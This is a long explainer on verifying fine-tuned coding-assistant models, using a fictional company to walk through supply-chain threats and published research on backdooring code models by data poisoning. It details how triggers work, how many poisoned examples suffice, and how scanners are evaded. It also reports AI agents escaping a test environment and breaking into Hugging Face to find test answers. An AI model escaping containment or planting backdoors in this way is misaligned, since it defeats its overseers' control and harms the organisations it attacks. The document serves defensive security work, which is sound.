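# Verifying fine-tuned models and adapters for AI coding assistants customised on internal code

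## What does an organisation need to verify when it fine-tunes a coding assistant?

An AI coding assistant is a program, usually a code editor plug-in, that sends a developer's code and questions to a large language model and returns completions, answers or file edits. The model consists mainly of weights, which are billions of numbers that its maker set by training it on text and code, most of it public. That training did not include a company's private libraries, so an unmodified assistant tends to guess at internal function names and miss the company's coding conventions. Organisations that want better suggestions adapt the assistant to their own code, and some do so by changing the weights.

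Fine-tuning produces a new model, and someone has to decide whether developers may use it. Verifying the model means establishing that the files on the server are the intended ones, that they came from the base model and code on record, and that nobody has planted hidden behaviour in them. Software engineers already have good tools for tracing files, since they face the same problem with every library they download. Hidden behaviour is much harder to find in a model than in a library.

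### Three ways to fit an assistant to internal code

Retrieval adds internal code to the prompt without changing the model's weights. Google Cloud's *Code customization overview* describes this method in Gemini Code Assist Enterprise, which keeps a private index of the customer's repositories, searches it for code similar to what the developer is writing, and adds the matches to the prompt. The service rebuilds the index every 24 hours, and Google does not train the model on the code. Context files are a simpler method. AWS is moving customers of its Amazon Q Developer plug-ins to a successor, Kiro, which reads a project's architecture and conventions from "steering files". Neither method produces a new model to verify. A malicious comment in a repository can still mislead the assistant, but it is readable text, and deleting it removes the problem at the next indexing.

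Fine-tuning is further training of a base model (the already trained model that an organisation starts from) on a smaller, chosen set of data, here internal code. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each fine-tuned copy needs as much storage as the base model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, for which one fully fine-tuned copy takes up 350 GB and a hundred take up about 35 TB.

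Their alternative was to freeze the base model and train an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour when loaded with it. In their GPT-3 example, an adapter took 35 MB, and a hundred adapters plus the shared base model took about 354 GB. The method, called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), is now common in commercial services. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes it as the method Microsoft Foundry uses for fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a training service for open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), offers only LoRA.

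Retrieval is simpler and safer than fine-tuning, and support for unusual languages is probably a better reason to fine-tune than speed. When GitHub (2024) opened a limited beta of fine-tuned models for its assistant Copilot, it gave the example of finance companies with old COBOL code. Google's index for Gemini Code Assist covers a fixed list of languages that does not include COBOL. GitHub also argued that retrieval was too slow for completions that appear as a developer types. That reason looks weaker now, because Gemini Code Assist uses retrieval for completions, and so does the assistant described in Tabnine's *Personalization*, which offers fine-tuning alongside it.

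### How an adapter changes the weights

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by several large matrices of weights. LoRA adds a correction to some of those matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

W' = W + (α/r)BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. The number r is the rank, which the team chooses and keeps small. Training adjusts only A and B. B starts out as all zeros, so at the first step the adapter changes nothing.

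A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A each have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so the adapter needs 131,072 numbers for this matrix, or 0.78% of the original. The count is proportional to the rank. University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* gives 262,144 for the same matrix at rank 32.

An adapter can change a model substantially even though its file is small. The product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so the correction can alter every one of the 16.8 million numbers in W. The low rank limits how varied those changes can be, but for many purposes the limit hardly matters. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the four model families they tried. If a method has enough capacity to teach a model a company's internal libraries, it presumably has enough to teach it a bad habit too.

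A team can keep the adapter as a separate file and load it next to the base model, or it can merge the two by computing W' once and saving the result as ordinary weights. Hu and colleagues recommended merging for speed, since the merged model does no extra work per request. Separate files are more convenient for verification because the base model's files stay as the publisher released them. Anyone can compare those files with the published originals, whereas a merged model's weights don't match any that others have published.

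### Who holds the weights in 2026

A customer can examine a model's weights only if the vendor hands over the files. Customers get them from Tinker and from the service in Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. Mistral AI's *Mistral Forge* describes a system for training models on company data and running them in the company's own infrastructure. Customers do not get the files for OpenAI's closed models, for the Amazon Nova models in AWS's *Import a SageMaker AI-trained Amazon Nova model*, or for the Gemini models in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*.

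| Service | What the customer can train | Where the weights end up |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, open models | Qwen, Gemma, Llama and GLM models; all weights, LoRA or both, depending on the model | Customer's own storage, free to export |
| Thinking Machines, Tinker | Open-weight models from 1 billion to over 1 trillion weights; LoRA only | Customer can download them |
| Mistral AI, Forge | Mistral's models, from pre-training to reinforcement learning | Customer's own infrastructure |
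| Tabnine | A custom model trained on chosen repositories | Customer's private installation |
| OpenAI | Some older GPT models; no new jobs from January 6, 2027 | OpenAI's servers |
| AWS, Nova | Amazon's Nova models | Storage that Amazon manages |
| Google Cloud, Gemini | An adapter of a chosen size | A Google Cloud region |

Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Code* (2025) describes a ready-made assistant that customers can buy, have fine-tuned on their private repositories, and run on their own machines with no outside connection.

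Copilot has offered two ways to use a fine-tuned model. In the 2024 beta, GitHub trained LoRA adapters on customers' repositories and hosted them on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. In a newer option, now in public preview, an enterprise can connect its own model by API key, and GitHub explicitly allows fine-tuned ones. According to GitHub's *Bring your own language model key in VS Code now available* (2026), individual developers can also connect models that run on their own machines. Those models work in chat but not for code completions.

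Customers of a closed, hosted model can keep records of the data they upload and test how the model behaves, but they cannot compare its weights with the base model's or scan them for signs of tampering. The vendor also decides when the model is retired. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model together with its base model, so every fine-tuned GPT-4.1 model will stop working on January 14, 2027, eight days after the last customers lose the ability to train a replacement.

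### An example: Tarn Freight

Tarn Freight is a fictional logistics company with 400 developers, 300 repositories and an in-house language for routing rules that no public model has been trained on. Its platform team wants an assistant that can write this language, and wants to hold the model's weights itself.

The team starts from Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, which it downloads from a public model hub. The download includes about 54 GB of weights, a tokenizer that cuts text into the units the model reads, a chat template that arranges instructions and questions into a single input, and a configuration file. These are all model artefacts, meaning files needed to run the assistant's model, and a change to any of them can change what developers see.

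Next a script copies code out of the 300 repositories, drops generated files and passwords, and turns the rest into training examples. Everyone who can commit to one of those repositories can now influence the model, and so can the outsiders who wrote any library that a developer once copied in. Few people at Tarn Freight think of this step as a security boundary. GitHub's beta also trained on records of how developers had responded to earlier suggestions, so those responses could influence the model too.

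Training takes a weekend on the company's own GPU servers and produces a LoRA adapter. After each pass through the data, the training program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. The team picks the checkpoint that scores best on its coding tests, merges the adapter into the base model, and compresses the result from 16 bits per weight to 4. This reduces the model from 54 GB to roughly 14 GB, so it can run on cheaper hardware.

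The compressed model goes into an internal registry, which stores model files by name and version number. A server loads whatever file the registry lists as "tarn-coder, latest" and answers requests from developers' editors. Copilot's chat window connects to the server with an API key, and a separate plug-in handles completions.

By now the team has produced a data set, several checkpoints, an adapter, a merged model and a compressed model, and only the compressed model reaches developers. At least four groups were involved: the base model's publisher, the hub, the people who write Tarn Freight's code and the platform team. Google describes the same general pattern, in which one team trains a large model, another fine-tunes it and a third builds it into an application. The teams may belong to different companies, and someone could tamper with the model at each handover.

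### Backdoors, triggers and poisoning

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a certain cue, called the trigger, is present. Suppose Tarn Freight's model writes sound code everywhere except in the repository "customs-payments", where it tends to leave out a check on who is making a request. The repository's name is the trigger, so a developer who tests the model only in other repositories will find nothing wrong.

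Triggers can take forms other than odd strings of characters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists long text templates, topics and cues that carry over from one language to another, and suggests thinking of a trigger as a kind of condition. This makes testing harder, because a team can search for a suspicious word far more easily than for an unknown condition.

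An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means planting examples that teach the model the unwanted behaviour. Attackers can also edit the weights directly if they have access to them, or publish an adapter that already contains the backdoor for others to use. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the model omits the check in 45 of 50 requests from "customs-payments", the rate is 90%. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of clean models, inputs or examples that it wrongly flags. A detector with a high false-positive rate is of little use to a platform team because the team will soon stop reading its warnings.

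Fine-tuning can also do unintended damage. Li and colleagues found that entirely harmless training examples can weaken a model's safety training, making it less likely to refuse dangerous requests, for instance. They call this drift. A broad set of ordinary tests has a fair chance of catching drift because it needs no trigger, whereas a backdoored model can pass the same tests every time.

### Hashes, signatures, attestations and bills of materials

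A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a modern formula nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. Tarn Freight can therefore check its download by comparing the file's hash with the one on the publisher's page. But each version of a model has its own hash, with no visible relation to the previous version's, so only a record can connect the compressed model to the merged model.

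A digital signature ties a file's hash to a signer. The signer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact file.

An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact. Tarn Freight's training job could issue one stating which base model and data set produced an adapter, with all three identified by hash. An intruder who controls the training server can make it sign a false statement, so the attestation is reliable only if that server is secure.

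A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components that went into an artefact. These are libraries and their versions for ordinary software, but for Tarn Freight's model they would include the base model, the data set, the tokenizer and the training software. The list is most useful after something goes wrong with a component. If the publisher withdraws a version of the base model, for example, the team can look up which of its own models were built from it.

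Together these records make up a model's provenance, the account of who made it, from what and how. The part that traces one model back to another is its lineage. A company can use the records in an admission rule, a condition that software enforces before deployment. For example, a rule might allow only models with a valid signature from the platform team to be loaded onto the server.

### Why nobody can review weights like source code

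All of these tools come from ordinary software, where engineers can also read the source code. When a signature shows that a library comes from a certain version of its source, an engineer can open that version and compare it with the previous one. If someone has removed a security check, the comparison shows the missing line. Reviewers sometimes miss such changes, but the evidence is there in a form that people can understand.

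Programmers cannot review weights the way they review code. If Tarn Freight compares its merged model with the base model, it gets millions of small numerical differences in every matrix that the adapter changed. Some encode the routing language. Others might encode the behaviour in "customs-payments", but no reader can tell by looking which ones do, or whether any do. Researchers can search weights for statistical signs of tampering, so Google's description of a model as an "uninspectable collection of weights" is a little too strong, but it is accurate about the kind of review that programmers do.

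Google recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature before every use, but notes that this guarantee assumes a trustworthy training system. Tarn Freight would also need to trust its training data. If one of the 300 repositories held poisoned examples on the day of the export, the model could have a correct hash, a valid signature and an accurate bill of materials, and still contain a backdoor. To find it, the team would have to search the training examples, analyse the weights or test the model's behaviour, and any of these methods could miss a trigger the team had not thought of.

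## Where can an attacker change the model, and what has happened so far?

Tarn Freight's model depends on the public hub, the company's own repositories, the training software, the training job, the internal registry and the serving system. An attacker who gained control of any one of these could change what the assistant suggests. In the 2026 incidents, however, attackers mostly tried to steal passwords and access keys. They hid ordinary malware in model repositories and software packages, and did not change how the models behaved. Public reports up to early December 2026 appear to contain no confirmed case of a criminal or spy using a backdoor in learned weights against a company, though one disputable case from 2025 comes close.

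### Entry points in Tarn Freight's pipeline

An outsider has no access to Tarn Freight's systems. A compromised supplier provides something the company already trusts, such as a software package. An insider, or a thief with an employee's password, can write to the relevant files.

| Stage | Outsider | Compromised supplier | Insider or stolen account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model hub | Publishes a lookalike model or takes over an abandoned name | Publisher or hub delivers altered files | Points the download script at another model |
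| Internal repositories | Gets bad code into a public library that developers copy in | Contractor commits poisoned code | Any developer commits poisoned code |
| Training dependencies | Publishes a package under a misleading name | Delivers a hijacked release of a real package | Adds a package or changes its version |
| Training job | Needs a way in first | Training software alters data or weights | Changes the data, the settings or a checkpoint |
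| Internal registry | Needs a way in first | Registry software has a flaw or a bad update | Overwrites "tarn-coder, latest" |
| Serving system | Needs a way in first | Gateway or server software alters requests | Changes the chat template or loads another adapter |

The hub is the easiest place for an outsider to attack, since anyone can open an account and publish a model. The attacker still has to get Tarn Freight to download it, usually by giving it a familiar name. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with advanced AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) also worry about model swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the real one with it. They recommend signing checkpoints and verifying their origin at each stage of development. That should catch a swap, but it doesn't help if the publisher's original model was already bad.

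Internal repositories are a less obvious entry point. Banerjee and Aarne argue that poisoning the data for later stages of training mostly requires inside access, because AI companies keep that data private. Relatively few people at an AI company have such access, but every developer at Tarn Freight has it as part of the job. The poisoned code doesn't have to run in a product, since even a file in a forgotten test folder reaches the training set unless the export script skips it.

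Banerjee and Aarne mention one way that attackers without inside access can poison later training. If a company trains on its users' ratings, attackers can coax bad answers out of the model and rate them highly. An assistant that learns from accepted suggestions, as GitHub's 2024 beta did, has a similar weakness, although its feedback comes from the customer's own developers.

Training dependencies are the packages that the training script installs, often more than a hundred once each package's own dependencies are included. They run with the same rights as the training job, so a hijacked package could add examples to the data, alter the adapter as the job saves it, or copy the source code of all 300 repositories to somebody else's server. Members of the platform team can do all of this directly and have more power over the model than any other insiders. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu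 and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned data sets and poisoned checkpoints as two ways to make a coding agent (an assistant that runs commands as well as suggesting code) execute an attacker's code.

An attacker who can write to the registry doesn't need to train anything, because overwriting one file changes the assistant for all 400 developers. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers put a working backdoor into a model by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small computing units inside each layer. *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (The Hacker News, 2026) lists insiders, attackers with a stolen account or access to a build pipeline, and anyone who publishes a modified model on a hub among those who could do this. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, adds that an attacker could also break into a storage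 system, which exposes models a company develops itself as well as those it downloads.

An attacker who controls the serving system's configuration doesn't need to change the weights. They could add a hidden instruction to every prompt, load a second adapter, or send requests from "customs-payments" to another model. A hash check on the weights would still pass in each case.

### Who would want to

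Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely to tamper with an AI model. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely, and add AI agents that pursue their own goals as a fourth threat. They largely discount ordinary criminals, arguing that ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort.

Their ranking concerns the most advanced models and American national security, so it needs adjusting for a logistics company. Few intelligence services would spend months on Tarn Freight's routing language. A disgruntled developer or a thief with a stolen password seems a more realistic worry. The argument about criminals fits the incidents of 2026, but it may not hold for long. A backdoor in an assistant that only suggests code gives a criminal a vulnerability that might reach production months later. If the assistant also runs commands on developers' machines, the backdoor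 can immediately fetch the passwords these criminals are already after.

### Pickle files can run code

The threat most often seen in practice is a model file that runs code on the computer that loads it, before anyone types a prompt and regardless of what the model has learned.

The main problem is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Most supply data, such as numbers or text, while others make Python find a function by name and call it. PyTorch, the library that many teams use for training, needs these function calls to rebuild its matrices. But the file determines which function Python calls, so an attacker can name one that starts a program. Python's documentation warns users to unpickle only data they trust.

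Malware in a model file runs with the permissions of whoever loads the file. On Tarn Freight's training server, that could mean access to the exported source code, the registry password and the key for signing models. An attacker could use that access to change an adapter's weights and then give the altered adapter a genuine signature.

PyTorch's developers reduced the danger in version 2.6, released in January 2025, by making its loading function accept only a short list of known functions by default. The restriction was previously optional, and in April 2025 the developers disclosed that a malicious file could bypass it in version 2.5.1 and earlier. Those versions remain exposed, as do scripts that switch the restriction off.

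Pickle is also still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas and colleagues, 2025) found it in 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. About 15% of those would not load under a restrictive policy, which gives their users a reason to turn the protection off.

### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face developed a replacement called safetensors, which can hold only matrices and descriptions of them. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of a header. The header lists each matrix by name, with its shape, number type and position in the file, and everything after the header is numbers. The format has no way to encode a function call, so a program that reads it correctly has nothing to execute.

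A bug in the program that reads a safetensors file could still let an attacker in, as with any file format. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the safetensors library in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code. The format therefore largely solves the problem of weight files that run malicious code. It doesn't restrict the values of the weights, so a safetensors file can still contain a backdoored model.

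Tarn Freight could use safetensors for its base model and adapter and still load pickle files without noticing. Besides weights, a training program commonly saves other data in a checkpoint, such as the state of the optimiser (the part that decides how far to move each weight), and it often uses pickle for this data. If the weekend's training crashes and an engineer resumes it from a checkpoint, the program loads those files. Some loading programs also load a pickle version of the weights when they find no safetensors version, unless the team disables this.

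### Remote model code and chat templates

A model's weights need a program that arranges them into layers. Hugging Face's Transformers library includes such programs for well-known models. For a new or unusual design, the publisher can put the Python code in the model's repository, and the library will download and run it if the user sets an option called "trust_remote_code". Storing the weights in the safetensors format doesn't prevent this code from running. A team that needs the option can read the code first and pin the download to the exact version it read, because otherwise the publisher can change the code later.

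Chat templates, which arrange the model's input, are easier to overlook. A template is a small text file or a field inside a larger one. Most are written in Jinja, which web developers use to fill in pages. Jinja has conditions and loops, so a template can behave differently when a certain word appears in the question.

Templates create two risks. The first is ordinary code execution. Until a fix in May 2024, llama-cpp-python, a popular library for running compressed models, processed the template inside a model file without isolating it, so a malicious template could run commands on the machine. Transformers processes templates in a restricted environment meant to prevent this.

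The restricted environment does not prevent the second risk, in which the template gives the model hidden instructions. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, Fogel and colleagues (2026) built templates that did this only when a trigger was present, and tested them on 18 models. The trigger reduced the models' average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%, and the researchers measured no loss without it. The altered files also passed every automatic security scan on Hugging Face.

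This is a full backdoor, but it is easier for a defender to check because it is entirely in readable text. An engineer at Tarn Freight can compare the template with the publisher's original in a few minutes, which is impossible for 27 billion weights, but someone has to be assigned to do it.

### How often hub scanners miss malware

Hugging Face scans uploads with antivirus software and with tools made for model files. One of the best known of these tools is Picklescan, an open-source program that checks the functions a pickle file would call against a list of dangerous ones. Hugging Face also shows results from several security companies' scanners on its model pages.

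A list of dangerous functions is never complete, because Python and its packages contain a vast number of functions, and plenty of harmless-looking ones can start a program indirectly. Scanners also have to read a file exactly as PyTorch does. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that Picklescan had not flagged. The files were deliberately broken after the harmful part. Python follows a pickle's instructions as it reads them, so the malware ran before loading failed, but the scanner hit the error and reported nothing. Hugging Face removed the models, and the scanner now handles such files. In December 2025 another security company, JFrog, described three more flaws in Picklescan, each of which let a malicious file pass as clean. The maintainers had fixed them that September.

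*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested scanners more systematically. It identified 22 ways that five machine-learning frameworks load pickle files, and existing scanners entirely missed 19 of them. It also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse. Even the best scanner missed attacks built on 89% of them.

That 89% comes from researchers who were trying to evade the scanners, so it is not the share of real malware that gets through. Nobody can measure that share directly, because malware that every scanner missed goes uncounted. I expect scanners to catch most low-effort attacks and few careful ones. For Tarn Freight, refusing all pickle files from outside is simpler than relying on a scanner to sort them.

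### Fake and abandoned names on the hub

The best-known hub incident of 2026 involved a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. On May 7, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found malware in the copy's Hugging Face repository, "Open-OSS/privacy-filter". Their report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), describes a page copied almost word for word from OpenAI's, except that it told users to run a script. On Windows, the script quietly downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials. The code that fetched the malware was in a function whose name suggested an integrity check.

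The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer first reported over 200,000 downloads and called the count "likely artificially inflated". Its updated report gives 244,000 and says "almost certainly". The likes support this, since 657 of the 667 came from accounts whose names followed two patterns that looked automatically generated. The number of real victims could be far smaller than the download count and can't be estimated from it.

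Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run its files on Windows to treat the computer as fully compromised, wipe it, and replace every password and key stored there. At Tarn Freight, those could include the ones an engineer uses to access the registry.

No file format would have prevented this attack, because the users ran the malware themselves. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with nearly the same script, all uploaded from another account on April 24. Two had names that included Qwen3.6, the family that Tarn Freight's base model belongs to, and several included "GGUF", a file format for compressed models that people run on their own machines. An engineer looking for a compressed version of Qwen could easily have come across one of these repositories. Tarn Freight compresses its own model, which happens to avoid this problem.

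Downloading a model by its correct name is not always safe either. In September 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, somebody else could register the same name and upload a new model at the old address. Any script that still used the old name would download the new owner's files. As a demonstration, the researchers used this to run their own code in Google's and Microsoft's model-hosting services, both of which offered models whose original publishers' accounts no longer existed. Comparing the new files with a hash recorded at the first download, or with a private copy of the original model, would expose the substitution.

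### Hijacked software packages

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes requests from applications to many language models. A company like Tarn Freight might put it between developers' editors and the model server, where it would handle every prompt and hold the access keys. On March 24, 2026, two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on PyPI, the public index from which Python users install packages. They contained a program to steal cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys, and similar secrets.

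LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the compromised package was online for about 40 minutes. An alert from Britain's National Health Service, *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, reports that it was uploaded at 10:39 UTC and quarantined at 13:38, about three hours later. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed the package through pip, Python's installer, up to 16:00. A team checking its logs should use the longest of these windows, since that adds almost no work.

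LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they used in their automatic build process. The attackers seem to have bypassed that process by using stolen credentials to upload packages directly to PyPI. The public source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. Customers who ran the official container image (a bundle of the program and everything it needs) were unaffected because its build file specified the exact version of each package. The attack put people at risk if their scripts installed the newest version, including some who got LiteLLM only as a component of other software.

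Attackers have also begun to use the coding tools themselves. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a self-copying program called Miasma that ran when a developer merely opened an infected project folder in an editor or an AI coding tool. On June 5, 2026, after one developer opened such a folder in VS Code, 73 of Microsoft's GitHub repositories went offline within 105 seconds. The incident did not involve a model, but a program that spreads through repositories could also add code to them, and Tarn Freight's next export would turn that code into training data.

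### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

A break-in at the hub would be worse than any fake repository, since an attacker could then alter genuine models without changing their names. In July 2026, an intruder got into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to July 9–13 and Hugging Face's first announcement to July 16. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI models were responsible. They had escaped from a test environment and were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test.

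Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the entry to a malicious data set. The hub processes uploaded data sets automatically, and this one made a processing server run code through a loading script and a template in a configuration file. These are similar to remote model code and chat templates, respectively. From there the agents collected credentials and moved into several internal systems, where they reached a limited number of internal data sets. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

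Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models or data sets, and it verified that its published software packages were clean. I find this fairly reassuring, partly because the agents wanted test answers and had no obvious reason to alter models. However, Hugging Face was assessing its own systems. A company that had recorded its base model's hashes before July could check a fresh download itself. OpenAI reported that its internal artefact repository, a system much like Tarn Freight's registry, was also compromised.

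### Backdoors in learned weights

In an early demonstration in July 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company uploaded the edited model, called PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face under a publisher name one letter different from EleutherAI's. The planted error was harmless, but a user who ran the usual tests would not have noticed it, because the model's accuracy on a standard test was within 0.1 percentage points of the original's.

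The nearest thing to a real case came two years later. Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a widely used Chinese model, by placing text in public GitHub repositories that DeepSeek used for training. The text later let users get past the model's safety rules. They count this as an attack "in the wild". If they are right, one person changed a major model with no access to DeepSeek.

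I am less sure what the case shows, because outsiders can see that the model responds to the planted text but would need DeepSeek's training records to establish how it learned to do so. The effect was also quite different from what Tarn Freight has to fear, since it helped users misuse a chatbot and did not affect developers using the model in good faith.

Microsoft said in November 2026 that it had not seen attackers use its neuron-editing technique, but that covers only one new method and is little evidence about backdoors in general. The wider lack of known cases is also weak evidence that attackers aren't using them, because a learned backdoor would be hard to recognise even after it had done damage. Malware leaves a file that an antivirus company can analyse and a server address that investigators can trace. If a backdoored assistant leaves out a permission check in "customs-payments",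 the result looks like an ordinary bug, and whoever fixes it has little reason to suspect the model. A backdoor that makes an agent run a strange command would be easier to notice, if someone logs the commands.

Still, the simplest explanation for the lack of cases is probably that attackers haven't needed learned backdoors. In 2026, a fake model page and a hijacked package each gave them a way to steal passwords without any machine learning. Tarn Freight should therefore start with ordinary precautions: safetensors files, fixed package versions, a reviewed chat template and few people with write access to the registry. These also block several ways of planting a backdoor in the weights. They don't stop a developer from committing a poisoned example to the company's own code, because doing so involves no malware and breaks no access rule.

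## How much poisoned data does it take to put a backdoor in a coding model?

A Tarn Freight developer who wanted to poison the model would have to get bad examples into the company's repositories without a colleague noticing. That is far easier with 20 examples than with 20,000, and published experiments span that range. Twenty examples were enough to make small models write a fixed false description whenever they saw a certain line of code. About 100 were enough to train a customer-service agent to leak private data. It took around 1,200 to give coding agents a backdoor that worked most of the time in unfamiliar repositories.

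### How a few examples teach a rule

Fine-tuning works through the examples in small batches. For each batch, the training program measures how badly the model predicts the text of the examples (the loss) and adjusts the weights to reduce it. With poisoned data, the total loss has two parts:

L = L_clean + L_poisoned

Suppose 50 poisoned examples from "customs-payments" leave out the permission check, and all the other training code includes it. A model that always writes the check has a high loss on the poisoned examples, and one that never writes it has a high loss on the clean ones. Training can lower both losses only by teaching the model to leave out the check in "customs-payments" and write it everywhere else. Language models easily have the capacity to learn this exception. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls this a learned "conditional instruction".

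The examples have to be consistent. If "customs-payments" also contains plenty of older code with the check in place, training on that code works against the backdoor. An attacker therefore does better with a trigger that clean examples rarely contain. Adding clean code from other repositories does little to weaken a backdoor, because it leaves the number of poisoned examples unchanged and doesn't contain the trigger, even though it reduces the poisoned share of the data.

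### Early attacks on code completion

Schuster and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this kind of attack on code completion in *You Autocomplete Me*. They added a few files to the training data of two completion models, which then tended to suggest an insecure encryption mode. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) note in *Poison with Style* that the backdoor was active whenever a program used an encryption function, so anyone who tested such code could encounter it. Schuster and colleagues also built a targeted version, which made the bad suggestion mainly in files from a chosen repository or developer, much like the backdoor in "customs-payments".

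Their training files contained the insecure code where a static analysis tool (a program that searches code for known weaknesses) could find it. TrojanPuzzle, an attack by Aghakhani and colleagues (2024), hid the code in docstrings, the notes in which Python programmers explain their functions. Because docstrings never run, analysis tools tend to skip them, but a language model learns from them as it does from any other text. The poisoned files also left out the most suspicious words, and the model learned to fill them in.

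CodeBreaker (Yan et al., 2024) used a large language model to rewrite vulnerable code so that neither static analysis nor other language models recognised the weakness. This disguise helps hide both the poisoned training data and the vulnerable code that the backdoored model later suggests to developers.

### Count matters more than share

Most of the early studies poisoned more than 1% of the training data. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried much smaller amounts. They fine-tuned three small models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, to write short descriptions of Java functions. The trigger was a line of code that never runs, and each poisoned example paired it with the same false description. Such a backdoor could make a model describe a dangerous function to a reviewer as safe.

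Twenty poisoned examples among 454,451 (0.004% of the data) produced a working backdoor. In a training set of 300,000, 20 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate above 80%.

Batch size also mattered. With 0.05% of the examples poisoned, the simplest trigger worked on CodeT5 more than 30% of the time when the program updated the weights after every example, but never with larger batches. This is likely because the clean examples in a larger batch partly reduce the poisoned one's effect. Teams with little GPU memory often use small batches, so this could affect a company training on its own servers.

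Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations (Souly et al., 2025) also found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data, this time in general language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in the prompt, although the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

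Percentages are therefore a poor basis for a safety rule. If Tarn Freight's export produced 200,000 examples and the team capped each developer's share at 1%, a single developer could still supply 2,000.

Attackers can also make a fixed number of poisoned examples more effective by choosing which examples to poison. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) used a stand-in model to measure how strongly the trigger in each candidate example pushed towards the attacker's answer, then poisoned the highest-scoring ones. The attacker needed no control over training. Attack success fell by at most three percentage points when the victim's model had a different design from the stand-in.

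One of their tests used models that judge whether code contains a vulnerability. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, two triggers made of inert code reached attack success rates of 70.7% and 73.9%, and a renamed variable reached 92.8%. There are only two possible answers, and an unpoisoned model already gave the attacker's answer about 56% of the time, so poisoning added only 14 and 18 points for the inert-code triggers, compared with 4 and 2 points for randomly chosen examples. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed within one point of an unpoisoned model's.

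### Vulnerable code that fits its surroundings

A backdoor that outputs a fixed sentence or a yes-or-no answer is simple to plant. The one in "customs-payments" would have to produce different vulnerable code for each request. Tran and colleagues built something close to that. Their trigger was the formatting style of the developer's own code, such as the layout an automatic formatter produces. The victim's existing files supply the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to slip a strange phrase into anyone's prompt.

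Researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, first to recognise formatting styles and then to write vulnerable code when the chosen style appeared. The training set had between 13,638 and 32,706 examples, depending on the weakness they wanted the model to introduce. In the most successful attack, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters left out proper input checks on 95% of triggered prompts. Its scores on two standard programming tests fell by less than 6%.

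Those counts are the sizes of the training sets, not the smallest numbers that would work. The attacker in this scenario also controls the whole training process and publishes the finished model for others to download, so the study is more relevant to Tarn Freight's choice of base model than to what one of its developers could do with a few commits.

If a company formats all its code in the style that triggers a backdoor, the backdoor is active in every test the company runs on its own code, and an unusual number of missing input checks might reveal it. Public programming tests written in another style would not reveal it.

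### Assistants that run commands

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, describe three ways to poison an agent:

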